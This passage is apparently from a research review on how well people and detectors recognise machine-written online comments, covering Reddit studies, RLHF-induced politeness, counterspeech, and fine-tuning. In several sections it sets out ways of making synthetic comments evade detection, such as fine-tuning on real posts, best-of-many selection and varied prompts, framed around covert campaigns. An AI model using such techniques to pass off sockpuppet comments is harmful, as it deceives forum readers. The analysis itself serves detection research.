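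The team tested whether people and agents meant similar things by the same words. They chose 15 important terms for each community, such as "grief" for offmychest, and converted each use, in context, into an embedding. They then measured the distance between the average embedding for human uses and the average for agent uses, and divided it by the usual variation within each site.

| Community | Difference in how people and agents use key terms |
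|---|---|
| Offmychest | 0.72 |
| Philosophy | 0.54 |
| Technology | 0.33 |
| Consciousness | 0.18 |
| Trading | 0.17 |

The agents were closest to people on trading and furthest from them on offmychest. This fits the idea that authorship is harder to detect when comments make standard arguments, and it is compatible with the high pass rate for synthetic finance comments. Goyal and colleagues suggest that agents do well on consciousness because the models' training data probably contain a lot of philosophy of mind.

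The results also support the idea that missing personal experience matters more on some forums. Across the five communities, agents used "I" 72% less than people did in posts and 49% less in comments. On offmychest, the agents' lack of first-person and emotional language was one of the main differences in style.

But comments with similar ideas can still differ in style. Technology ranked in the middle for its use of concepts, yet it had one of the two largest differences in style, mainly because the agents' writing was more complex. Style differences were also fairly even across topics, averaging between about 0.25 and 0.33 standard deviations.

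Software could tell the two sites apart on every topic. The best classifier was right 95% of the time, and between 89% and 95% of the time on a community it had not seen in training. On some topics, therefore, human readers may be unable to tell who wrote a comment even when the text contains plenty of evidence that a program can use.

This comparison uses the site, rather than an AI detector, to identify where each text came from. The labels are imperfect because people configure the agents and may have influenced what they wrote. The agents were also writing for other agents, and someone trying to fool Reddit users would presumably ask for a different style. The study had no human judges, and none of its five communities was about politics, so it cannot test the most striking result from the expert judgements.

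### Suspected machine text across Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text on Reddit itself by running Fast-DetectGPT on comments posted in 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. They grouped the subreddits into five kinds. They only considered comments of at least 250 tokens (very roughly 190 words), which left about nine million, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%.

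| Kind of subreddit | Share of the comments examined | Share of all detections | Highest monthly rate | Average words, human / machine-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience) | 264 / 335 |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice) | 265 / 339 |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics) | 253 / 419 |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers) | 317 / 459 |
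| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny) | 221 / 349 |

The monthly peaks reflect where people post suspected machine text, not how easily readers notice it. They are much higher on r/askscience than on r/politics, which appears to fit the expert judgements, but readers might notice machine text in either place. La Cava and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because chatbots are convenient for answering questions, while people in discussions want to express their own views.

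The peaks also make the pattern look clearer than it is. The discussion subreddits supplied 16% of the comments but 21% of the detections, so their overall detection rate was above average, although La Cava and colleagues describe them as having the lowest use of machine text. The rate was lowest in the social support subreddits, at about half the average.

Differences between human and machine-labelled comments are a better test. If a topic hides authorship, the two kinds of comment should resemble each other more on information forums than in political discussions. Their lengths do fit this prediction. Machine-labelled comments were 27% longer than human ones on information forums, 45% longer on identity forums and 65% longer on discussion forums. (The identity group included r/AskWomen and r/asktransgender, along with several political subreddits.)

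The team also used classifiers to measure the social function of each comment, such as sharing knowledge or expressing conflict. Human comments contained more conflict than machine-labelled ones on discussion and identity forums, but the team reports no such difference on information forums. If a model avoids conflict, its comments would stand out more in a political argument than in a factual explanation, which is consistent with the judges' remark about political correctness.

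In every kind of subreddit, human comments scored higher on "similarity" (expressing shared interests or outlooks), while machine-labelled comments scored higher on "status" (expressing appreciation or admiration for someone else). So machine-labelled comments had a recognisable manner even on information forums, where readers might expect plain facts. With millions of comments, however, a statistically significant difference can be too small to notice in a single comment.

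The measurements give little support to formality as an explanation. Human comments were about as difficult to read on discussion forums as on information forums, where people answer questions. They averaged 51 and 52 respectively on a standard reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, while comments on support forums averaged 64. This result hardly depends on the detector, because nearly all of the comments were labelled "human".

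Readers' votes do not follow the pattern of the expert judgements either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human and machine-labelled comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in about a quarter of them, and the machine-labelled comments scored higher in all but one of those, including two months on r/politics in 2024. Among posts, which start a thread, the machine-labelled ones scored lower than human ones on r/CryptoCurrency in four separate quarters. People can vote for a comment without thinking about who wrote it, so these scores don't necessarily show that machine-written text is harder to recognise in discussions of politics than of finance.

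### What the detector may have missed

Fast-DetectGPT looks for unusually predictable wording, so the differences between the two groups partly reflect the detector's own criteria. If a topic leads people and models to write in the same way, the detector may miss synthetic comments and catch only those that still look different. It may also flag people who write predictably.

False alarms probably affected some subreddits more than others. The detector flagged comments on r/teenagers even before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. La Cava and colleagues inspected these comments, found repetitive text without punctuation, and concluded that it probably came from older text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers were typing nonsense. The detector also flagged 7.5% of posts on r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, the highest rate for posts on any identity forum,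 but ChatGPT was unavailable for the first two months of that quarter.

The strict threshold reduces false alarms but must miss a lot of machine text. Lowering it from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated amount of such text. The length limit excluded about three-quarters of the collected comments, so the results provide little evidence about the short replies that make up most of Reddit.

Comments are difficult for Fast-DetectGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* reports how often the detector scored a randomly chosen synthetic comment higher than a randomly chosen human one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% for GPT-4o and between 55% and 66% for three other models. It was much higher for posts, at 88% to 97%. The comments could be as short as 200 characters, so performance on the longer ones examined by La Cava and colleagues may have been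 better.

In the same study's before-and-after comparison, machine-written posts increased more in informational communities than in hobby communities, by about two to three percentage points, but machine-written comments did not. The result for posts agrees with La Cava and colleagues that information forums attract somewhat more machine text. The comparison does not show whether readers there are worse at noticing it.

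## Why politically correct phrasing can look machine-written

The judges recruited by Park and colleagues were suspicious of "politically correct" wording. As a sign of machine authorship, the phrase describes a style of writing that a comment can have whichever side it takes, although people usually use the phrase to complain about someone's politics.

A politically correct commenter uses inclusive terms, such as "people experiencing homelessness" instead of "the homeless", and grants each side of a dispute some merit. They soften disagreement by opening with an acknowledgement ("I understand the frustration, but") and hedging the claim with "may" or "might". They also avoid insulting anyone, including politicians who aren't part of the discussion.

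Suppose someone called Dave blames cyclists for the traffic. A politically correct reply might say that both cyclists and drivers have valid concerns, and that it may help to remember that everyone wants to get home safely. A regular commenter might write, "Bike lanes aren't why you're late, Dave. You live 40 miles away." This second reply is hardly abusive, but it contradicts Dave, responds to what he wrote and risks annoying him. The guidelines for Park's annotators define politeness as making people feel good about themselves or feel that nobody is imposing on them. The first reply does both but tells Dave almost nothing.

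*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compares how a human and an AI annotator explained what was wrong with language that demeans disabled people. Both sided with disabled people, but the human wrote assertively and used labels such as "inspiration porn" and "infantilization", while the AI tended to use phrases like "may reinforce stereotypes" and avoided strong judgements. On this evidence, reluctance to judge is a better clue to machine writing than progressive opinions or inclusive vocabulary, which are also found in comments by committed human advocates.

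### How training produces the manner

A language model first learns to predict text, and its cautious phrasing comes from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Before that later training, it has no particular tendency to be polite. If its input is the start of a furious argument, the most likely continuation is also furious.

In one part of this training, developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. In another part, which covers harmful requests, refusals and harmless alternatives score higher than insulting or dangerous answers. A model could learn to avoid only the specific statements that raters object to, but being cautious in general also keeps its scores high, because hardly any rater objects to respect for everyone. This caution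 then carries over to harmless requests, such as a request for an irritable comment about cyclists.

Even a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit. Suppose they choose the more courteous of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the courteous answer then has a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the courteous answer by

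e^(0.41/β),

where β measures how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. A model that began by writing the courteous version half of the time would end up writing it 69% of the time with β at 0.5, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a mild taste can produce a nearly uniform style.

Wang and colleagues describe one reader in the nine-language study who liked sincere and uplifting answers on the Chinese site Zhihu. Many of the human answers there were harsh, sarcastic or offensive about particular groups, so she often preferred a milder answer from a model, even though the models' opinions tended to be generic. Readers of the Zhihu answers almost always knew which ones were machine-written, so people can recognise this style and still prefer it.

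In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) more systematically measured what raters reward. A language model labelled which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as formality, and the researchers compared those labels with people's choices. Their measure, strength, multiplies kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the two answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the trait does not help predict the choice.

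In a collection of ratings called MultiPref, human raters mildly favoured formal language (with a strength of 0.10 to 0.13), and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a rater, favoured it a little more (0.17). But on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, people favoured confident statements (0.10) and disliked an avoidant tone (−0.07) and refusals (−0.05), so their votes would not teach a model to hedge. Ratings therefore explain the formality better than the hedging, which may come more from the training on harmful requests. All of these figures are correlations, and raters in both collections also favoured longer answers, which may happen to be more formal.

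Training can also make a model agreeable. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) argue that people speak differently to allies and opponents, while models stay cooperative with both. They also argue that raters reward agreement, so a model tends to affirm whatever it is replying to. A model's apparent balance may therefore be a concession to the previous speaker. In reply to an ally, the same tendency would produce a polite but one-sided comment, which readers who look only for even-handedness would miss.

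### Why it stands out in an argument

A courteous comment stands out in an argument where many people are rude. The contrast is probably sharper on subjects such as race, religion, gender and violence, where people lose their tempers and a model may become more careful because developers especially want to prevent offensive answers.

The readers in *The Collective Turing Test* treated courtesy as a clue that text was machine-written, and so did some players of an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game's two-minute chats, in which more than 1.5 million people tried to work out whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and many had instructions to use slang or make spelling mistakes. Some players associated formality and politeness with AI, so they made provocative remarks to see whether their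 partner would turn aggressive.

Players recognised a bot 60% of the time overall, but 68% of the time in about 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts. The heated subject may not explain the difference, because the rate stayed at about 60% in 13,000 conversations about religious beliefs, which can be just as touchy. Jannai and colleagues suggest that the bots may have lacked information about current conflicts, an explanation unrelated to tone.

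The game also let players insult the bot and see how it reacted, which readers of comments usually cannot do. Someone reading an old thread has only the comment, and a calm one could come from a machine or from a person who had not been provoked.

### What the measurements show

Judges can cite a clue that has little to do with authorship, as Jakesch's participants did, so we need to check whether the difference in tone is real. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested for this difference with software instead of human judges. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and r/politics, imitating particular users. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate these replies from an equal number of human ones.

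When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. To improve the imitations, the team then added ten of the user's own replies to the prompt, supplied related earlier posts, fine-tuned the models, and picked the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies. Not every step helped, but the best combinations lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70–80%.

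A second classifier used features that people can interpret, including word counts, emoji and a toxicity score, which estimates how abusive a text is. With the basic prompts, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models on all three sites. Better prompts removed much of the difference in hashtags and emoji between human and machine text, but toxicity moved up into the top three features on X and Reddit. In a separate count of words by theme, the two kinds of text still differed in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit.

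Pagan and colleagues call emotional language the clearest marker of artificiality, but their own rankings are less decisive. Average word length was the most useful feature on all three sites once the prompts had improved, and toxicity could rise in the rankings just because easier clues had gone. The rankings also don't show how large a difference is or in which direction it runs, since a model that was much too rude would be just as easy to classify as one that was too polite. The safest conclusion is that emotional tone was one of the differences that remained after a serious attempt to remove them.

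The same experiment supports the idea that assistant training leaves a recognisable style. Models without that training were harder to detect than models with it, and the team tested both kinds of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on real replies helped the assistant-trained models most, perhaps because it undid some of their earlier training. But these results concern style as a whole, not politeness alone. The models were also small by current standards, mostly with four to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though a version of Llama with 70 billion did no better at sounding human.

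In *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024) compared Swiss election candidates' comments on ten policy questions with comments that Mistral-7B wrote in the voice of a forum user arguing for or against. They describe the candidates' comments as concise and even emotional, and the model's as "verbose and more reserved". They also sorted each set into four groups by the variety of its wording. Average length ranged from 101 to 142 across the model's groups and from 12 to 35 across the candidates', so the model wrote roughly five times as much.

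The model's comments struck the researchers as more guarded than even those of election candidates, who have good reason to choose their words carefully. The researchers formed this impression by reading samples and did not measure it. Software had also translated the model's comments from English into German, which may have flattened their tone. The comments' length would be easy to correct, because the prompt did not ask for a short comment.

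### Polite replies to hate speech

Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts, is a hard test of tone because the post is already offensive. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) uses human replies written by Reddit users and by crowd workers whom earlier researchers had paid. Llama 2, a 2023 model, wrote the synthetic replies. In one, it answers a violent, misogynistic rant by recommending "empathy, understanding, and constructive dialogue".

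Software scored every reply for politeness from 0 to 7. The synthetic replies averaged 2.37, slightly above the human average of 2.14, and about 60% of each kind scored only 0 or 1. The difference was clearer near the top of the scale, where 20% of the synthetic replies and 12% of the human ones scored 6. Two research assistants who rated a sample by hand also found the synthetic replies more polite, and those from ordinary Reddit users the least polite.

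The same two assistants judged who had written each reply. Song and colleagues had used four methods to produce the synthetic ones.

| How Llama 2 produced the replies | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 100% | 7% |
| Several replies, with software choosing the best | 92% | 0% |
| Training towards a chosen outcome for the conversation | 98% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on existing counterspeech | 64% | 52% |

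Politeness alone cannot explain the near-perfect scores, so the judges must have had other clues. Someone who called a reply machine-written only if it scored 6 would have a hit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 12%, for an accuracy of 54%. Many synthetic replies used stock phrases such as "I would encourage you to", and many could have answered almost any hateful post. When a poster used a disability slur as a general insult, for instance, the model tended to reply that the word was unkind to people with mental disabilities. Reddit users were more likely to address what the poster meant. A polite lecture that missed the poster's point was therefore a more specific sign of machine writing than politeness.

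Fine-tuning removed most of the judges' advantage, lowering their accuracy to 55%. The fine-tuned replies ranged from very polite to rude and engaged more closely with the post. The two judges still agreed on 94% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.88, so they evidently shared an idea of how machine-written text sounds and kept applying it after it had stopped working. The false alarm rate also rose sharply, although the human replies came from the same two sources throughout. Perhaps the judges no longer had an obvious contrast in tone to guide them.

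### A calmer r/politics

If many people use such models to write political comments, whole forums might become more civil. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues looked for this effect in 6.9 million r/politics posts and comments, comparing the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Toxicity fell by enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile of the earlier range, and a separate measure of hostility also fell. Meanwhile, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative.

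The researchers also scored comments for anger, fear, surprise and sadness, and found no notable link between these emotions and the estimated use of language models. This is compatible with the change in tone because a comment can be angry without being abusive, and models may remove insults without removing the anger.

It is less certain that language models caused the decline. The American midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and tempers may have cooled afterwards. The researchers report several tests against that explanation for the growing political divide. Toxicity also fell among the comments they classed as human, which they interpret as a change in the forum's norms.

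However, that classification is weak. The researchers treated the 30% of comments with the lowest scores from an older OpenAI detector as machine-assisted and the rest as human. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although about three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT's release. It must therefore have given low scores to many comments that people wrote. Any claim about which comments became more civil depends on this classification, though the fall in toxicity does not.

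### When models write offensively

Politeness is typical of models trained as assistants, but other models can lack it. The original GPT-3 predates that training. In a 2022 test, most annotators judged 90.5% of its 792 statements about minority groups to be human-written. The figure was 92.9% for harmful statements and 90.2% for harmless ones, a gap small enough to be chance. If readers had treated offensiveness as proof of a human author, the gap should have been much larger. The high overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators mistook human writing for machine writing.

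Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison for newer models in *PersonaHate*. They produced a large collection of synthetic statements about 34 identity groups to train hate speech detectors. Annotators then tried to tell some of these statements from human posts taken from an existing hate speech collection. They correctly recognised 77.5% of the human posts but took 59% of the synthetic statements for human. This is a hit rate of 41% and a false alarm rate of 22.5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.53, so the annotators had some ability to tell the texts apart.

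This result shows that recent models can write about race, religion and sexuality without most readers noticing that a machine wrote the text, but it doesn't show how well readers recognise machine-written abuse. Only 13.9% of the whole collection counted as hate speech under the researchers' voting rule, so many of the texts in the test may have been inoffensive. The models also failed to produce a usable text for more than a third of the requests, and the remaining texts may be less cautious than the models' usual writing.

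Machine-written abuse may have its own weakness, a lack of variety. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, compared insulting sentences written by people with models' insulting versions of the same neutral sentences. The human set contained 390 different insults, and the models' sets contained between 293 and 367. The models also repeated their most frequent insults much more often. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common insult in the human set appeared 6,080 times.

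A reader cannot see that pattern in one comment, since people also swear repetitively. GPT-4.1, not human readers, did the judging in the study's evaluation, although Pletenev and colleagues call it a human evaluation. The model compared software trained on the two sets, not the insults themselves. The narrower vocabulary of abuse is therefore measurable, but nobody has shown that readers notice it. An insult in a single comment is at best modest evidence of a human author, and anyone running a covert campaign could add one.

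### How much a careful comment should raise suspicion

Careful phrasing is a stronger clue on a forum where few people write that way. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 comments are synthetic, so that any comment has a 10% chance of being synthetic before a reader considers its phrasing. Careful phrasing appears in 40% of the synthetic comments. It also appears in 10% of the human comments if the forum is blunt, and in 35% if it is courteous.

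| | Blunt forum | Courteous forum |
|---|---|---|
| Careful comments among the 100 synthetic | 40 | 40 |
| Careful comments among the 900 human | 90 | 315 |
| Chance that a careful comment is synthetic | 31% | 11% |
| Chance that any other comment is synthetic | 7% | 9% |

On the blunt forum, careful phrasing triples the probability that a comment is machine-written, but people wrote 90 of the 130 careful comments. On the courteous forum, it raises the probability by only about one percentage point. The forums differ because of their human commenters, since the model writes the same way on both.

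The calculation is simpler with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. On the blunt forum, careful phrasing is four times as common in synthetic comments as in human ones (40% against 10%), so the odds become 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. On the courteous forum this multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is only 40/35, or about 1.14.

Real ratios may be closer to the courteous forum's. In the counterspeech study, 20% of the synthetic replies and 12% of the human ones had a politeness score of 6, a ratio of about 1.7. A score of 6 would therefore raise a 10% suspicion that a reply is synthetic to about 16%. Synthetic comments can also be much rarer than one in ten. They made up about 0.2% of comments on r/changemyview during the Zurich experiment, and even a ratio of four would raise that to only 0.8%.

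Readers who notice three courteous features in one comment will probably overestimate the chance that it is synthetic, because they count related signs as separate evidence. Suppose one comment in ten is synthetic, and politeness, balance and the absence of insults are each four times as common in synthetic comments as in human ones. If the three signs were independent, a comment with all of them would have an 88% probability of being synthetic (odds of 64 to 9). If they always occurred together, they would count as a single sign, and the probability would be 31%. The true figure lies somewhere between, because people who write politely also tend to avoid insults and acknowledge the other side.

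### Who comes under suspicion by mistake

People who write carefully where others don't are the most likely to be wrongly accused of posting machine-written comments. In a heated thread, that includes anyone who tries to calm an argument, concedes a point to an opponent or replies to an insult without returning it. Jenny Campbell was first accused after she posted a supportive reply.

People who have to be polite for their work also risk being mistaken for machines. The human replies that misled Song's judges included formulas such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable". Crowd workers hired to write such replies often fall back on a template, and moderators or customer service staff who answer the same complaint many times a day might do the same. Their comments are polite and vague, like the synthetic replies, so even a reader who looks for more than politeness may misjudge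 them.

Inexperienced readers are especially likely to make this mistake. Russell's unpractised group, for example, attributed neutral journalism to machines. A mistaken suspicion can also harm the writer. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which people assessed writing by fictional freelancers. When participants suspected a freelancer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the person. There was some evidence that these suspicions harmed certain demographic groups more, but the penalty applied to all groups.

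## How the comment was made, how long it is and how many are seen together

Song's two judges recognised every reply that Llama 2 wrote from a single prompt, but did little better than guessing after the researchers had fine-tuned the model. Whether people can recognise Llama 2's comments therefore depends on how someone uses the model. It also depends on how long the comments are and whether the reader sees one or many.

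### GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Dawkins and colleagues used many more judges, 250 crowd workers, to compare two versions of GPT-4o. Of these, 130 judged tweets from the model as OpenAI supplied it, and 120 judged tweets from a version the team had fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets. Both versions wrote from a description of a topic and a stance. Each worker saw five groups of six tweets, on Covid-19, abortion, refugees, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and half of each group was synthetic.

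Two of the synthetic tweets were traps, one of which began "As an AI assistant". The team discarded every answer from anyone who labelled either trap as human. This removed more than a third of the workers, although all of them had long records of approved work on the site.

| | GPT-4o as supplied | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 | 120 |
| Judgements, not counting the traps | 3,640 | 3,360 |
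| Judgements kept | 2,212 | 2,156 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Some careless workers must have remained, because someone guessing at random would pass both traps a quarter of the time. If everyone who failed was guessing, about 17 guessers passed in one group and 14 in the other. The others who passed would then have been right about 64% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second.

The 53.9% may not reflect any skill. Excluding the traps, each worker judged 15 human tweets and 13 synthetic ones, so someone who called every tweet human would have scored 53.6%. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the workers had a little skill or just leaned towards answering "human". That leaning alone could not produce the 61.2%.

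### What fine-tuning changes

Each fine-tuning example nudges the model towards the next word that a real person wrote. The examples differ in nearly everything, including subject and opinion, so those nudges largely cancel out, but they reinforce the habits that most tweets share, such as brevity and loose punctuation. The main advantage over a prompt that asks for a casual style is that nobody has to list these habits or even know about them.

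The measurements fit this account. GPT-4o's tweets averaged about 210 characters, compared with 140 for people and 150 for the fine-tuned version. GPT-4o also used far more emojis than people did, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference. About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word, and the fine-tuned models swore at a similar rate, even though their training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. Fine-tuning cut hashtag use too far, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o used fewer than half as many hashtags as people did.

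The workers said they expected machine-written tweets to be formal, neutral, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. These expectations helped them judge tweets from the supplied model but misled them about tweets from the fine-tuned one. Even with the supplied model, they made poor use of emojis, which were the best clue. From the published effect size, I estimate that a reader who looked only at emojis would have been right between 86% and 96% of the time on an even mix of typical human and machine-written tweets, compared with 61% for the workers.

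Dawkins and colleagues tested people on tweets produced in only two ways, but tested software on tweets produced in several more. The table shows the software's accuracy on GPT-4o's tweets.

| How GPT-4o produced the tweets | Detector trained on tweets made the same way | GPTZero, a commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| From a description of topic and stance | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Paraphrasing a human tweet three times over | 94.0% | 77.5% |
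| Paraphrasing a human tweet once | 90.0% | 68.7% |
| Writing variations on a human tweet | 86.7% | 62.3% |
| From a description, after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% |

Machine-written tweets based on a human original were harder to detect than those generated from a description. Repeated paraphrasing of the original made them easier to detect, presumably because less of the human wording survived. The experts in Park's study judged rewritten comments, so their task may have been harder than if the same model had written the comments from scratch.

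The trained detector scored 71.6%, so the fine-tuned tweets still differed from human ones. But a defender would need a supply of tweets from the campaign's private model to use that difference. A detector trained on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o was right about the fine-tuned ones only 50% of the time.

### Two more fine-tuned models

Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, tested a fine-tuned model on only 16 people. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, on exchanges from 16 mostly political or conspiracy-minded subreddits. Participants then read ten comments, each with one real reply and four synthetic ones, and rated how human-like each reply seemed on a scale from one to five. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 3.87 when its prompt included the subreddit and the post's title, compared with 3.71 for the real replies.

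The paper describes such replies as indistinguishable from human ones, but nobody in the study had to tell them apart. The gap of 0.16 comes from about 160 ratings of each kind of reply. If individual ratings varied by about a point, as they often do on such scales, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the training, one with three passes through the data on a single processor and one with two passes on eight. I would treat the result as only weak support for Dawkins's finding.

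Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, tested only software as a detector. They gave Qwen3 8B three earlier replies by an X user and had it write that user's next reply, in English or German. They used one version of the model with prompting alone and fine-tuned another on 5,000 examples per language, which took about 100 minutes. They trained software to classify replies as human, prompted or fine-tuned.

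Münker and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's texts that the software finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right. Guessing among three equally large categories would score about 33 out of 100. The best combination of methods scored 83 in German and 80 in English for the prompted replies, but only 69 and 64 for the fine-tuned ones. As with the tweets, fine-tuning made the replies harder to tell from human writing but did not make them identical to it. They also write that single synthetic posts can look plausible while the overall patterns give them away. That is reasonable, but they did not test with human readers whether single posts look plausible.

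### Eleven words of Korean

Korean news comments are very short. In *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1.3 million of them, posted before ChatGPT's release and averaging 11 words. They then had 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write a million more. The prompts asked for informal language, emojis, small variations and natural emotion, and often included the article or real comments on it.

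Four people judged 140 of the synthetic comments and 70 of the originals. They saw each comment with the headline and the beginning of the article, and they could answer "uncertain".

| Judgement | Synthetic comments | Original comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| Uncertain | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| Machine-written | 19.3% | 10.5% |

The hit rate was therefore 19.3% and the false alarm rate 10.5%, for a d′ of about 0.39. This is slightly better than the near-chance result for SynthPAI's comments, which are about as long. But there were only 70 originals, and all four people judged the same ones. If they mostly agreed, the true gap between the rates could be anything from zero to about 18 points.

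The same paper's measurements help explain why short, casual text is so hard to judge. Some character appears at least twice in a row in 52% of the human comments but only 12% of the synthetic ones. Koreans repeat characters to show laughter, much as English speakers write "hahaha", and type rows of dots to trail off. Such repetition is therefore good evidence of a human author.

However, a comment of 11 words often has no repetition, so a reader mostly has to judge from its absence, which is much weaker evidence. About 48% of the human comments lack a repetition, compared with 88% of the synthetic comments. If half of the comments are synthetic, a missing repetition raises the chance that a comment is synthetic only from 50% to 65%.

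Formality is also of limited use. The models favoured set phrases such as "it seems", but people write "it seems" too.

Software has the same difficulty unless its developers train it on this kind of comment. The table gives F1 scores by length for the team's detector, for Fast-DetectGPT, and for GPT-4o given 100 labelled examples.

| Detector | More than 12 words | 6 to 12 words | Fewer than 6 words |
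|---|---|---|---|
| XDAC, trained on 2 million comments | 99.1 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.9 | 75.8 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o with 100 examples | 74.4 | 66.7 | 43.4 |

All three did worst on comments of fewer than six words. XDAC's high scores mean that even those comments contained evidence of their origin, but some of that evidence may come from how the team made them. Line breaks appeared in 10% of the human comments and almost none of the synthetic ones. Go and colleagues attribute this to how developers clean the models' training data. A simpler possible explanation is that they prompted for a list of ten comments in a fixed computer format, which leaves little reason to put a line break inside a comment. Someone who asked for one comment at a time might get different results.

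### Three comments about a swimming pool

A phrase that a model overuses can appear once without arousing suspicion. Dawkins and colleagues looked at why Llama 3 8B used the verb "believe" so often and found that many of its tweets about migrants began with "Can't believe". People also used the verb, but in many different ways.

Suppose a local paper reports that the council will close a swimming pool, and these three invented comments appear under the story:

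- "Can't believe they're closing the pool. My kids learned to swim there. Where are families supposed to go now?"
- "Can't believe the council signed this off. My mum goes twice a week for her hip. What are pensioners supposed to do?"
- "Can't believe nobody asked us. My neighbour taught lessons there for years. Who's supposed to teach the next lot?"

Any one of these comments would pass as human on its own, because it is short, responds to the story and includes the sort of personal detail that readers associate with a human author. Side by side, they all have the same opening, followed by a relative or neighbour who needs the pool, then a question containing "supposed to". They all argue that the closure will hurt people who depend on the pool, and they are all upset to the same moderate degree. None of them jokes about the state of the changing rooms or says that the pool lost money.

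This resemblance can be weak evidence of machine writing. Suppose one human comment in a hundred on such a story has the same three-part shape. Three comments picked at random would all have it only once in a million times. But a thread of 300 human comments would contain about three of them, so a moderator who read the whole thread and pulled out those three would have found nothing unusual. The resemblance is much stronger evidence if the moderator picked the comments for a reason other than their wording, for instance because three new accounts posted them within ten minutes. Even then, the commenters might all have copied a template from a campaign to save the pool.

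### Ten comments at a time

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whole sets of comments on YouTube videos about news, popular culture and technology. They compared people's comments from 2018 and 2019 with sets written by a single model and sets written by up to about 15 models. In some versions, they told the models which aspect of the video to discuss, using themes from the real comments.

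Sets of comments from a single model were narrower and more repetitive than sets from people. On a scale of how much the comments on a video differed in meaning, from 0 (all the same) to 1, people's comments averaged 0.65 and a single model's 0.56. Using several models raised this to 0.59, and giving each its own aspect raised it to 0.62. On a measure of repeated expressions, where lower is better, people scored 0.07 and single models 0.55.

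Variety fell as the sets of comments grew, and it fell faster for models than for people. A small synthetic set could be at least as varied as a human one, and the models' shortage of ideas showed only in larger sets. Changing the models' sampling settings, which control how random their word choices are, hardly helped. This was not a very strong test, though, because the comparison sets already used a fairly random setting and most of the alternatives were less random.

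Two annotators then rated 120 sets of ten comments from one to five, without knowing where the sets came from.

| Who wrote the ten comments | Naturalness | Diversity | Appropriateness to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.28 | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| One model | 2.74 | 3.47 | 3.81 |
| Several models | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.97 |
| Several models, each with its own aspect | 3.60 | 3.98 | 3.93 |

The annotators thought a single model's comments suited the videos as well as people's did but were much less natural. They did not have to say who wrote the comments. If they had called the less natural sets machine-written, the gap of about 1.5 points in naturalness, with a typical spread of about 0.7, would correspond to a d′ of around 2.2. That is far above anything reported for comments of a dozen words and not much below the 2.7 of Russell's practised readers, who judged whole articles. The same calculation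 gives about 0.9 for several models with separate aspects, so someone willing to do the extra work could hide much of the difference.

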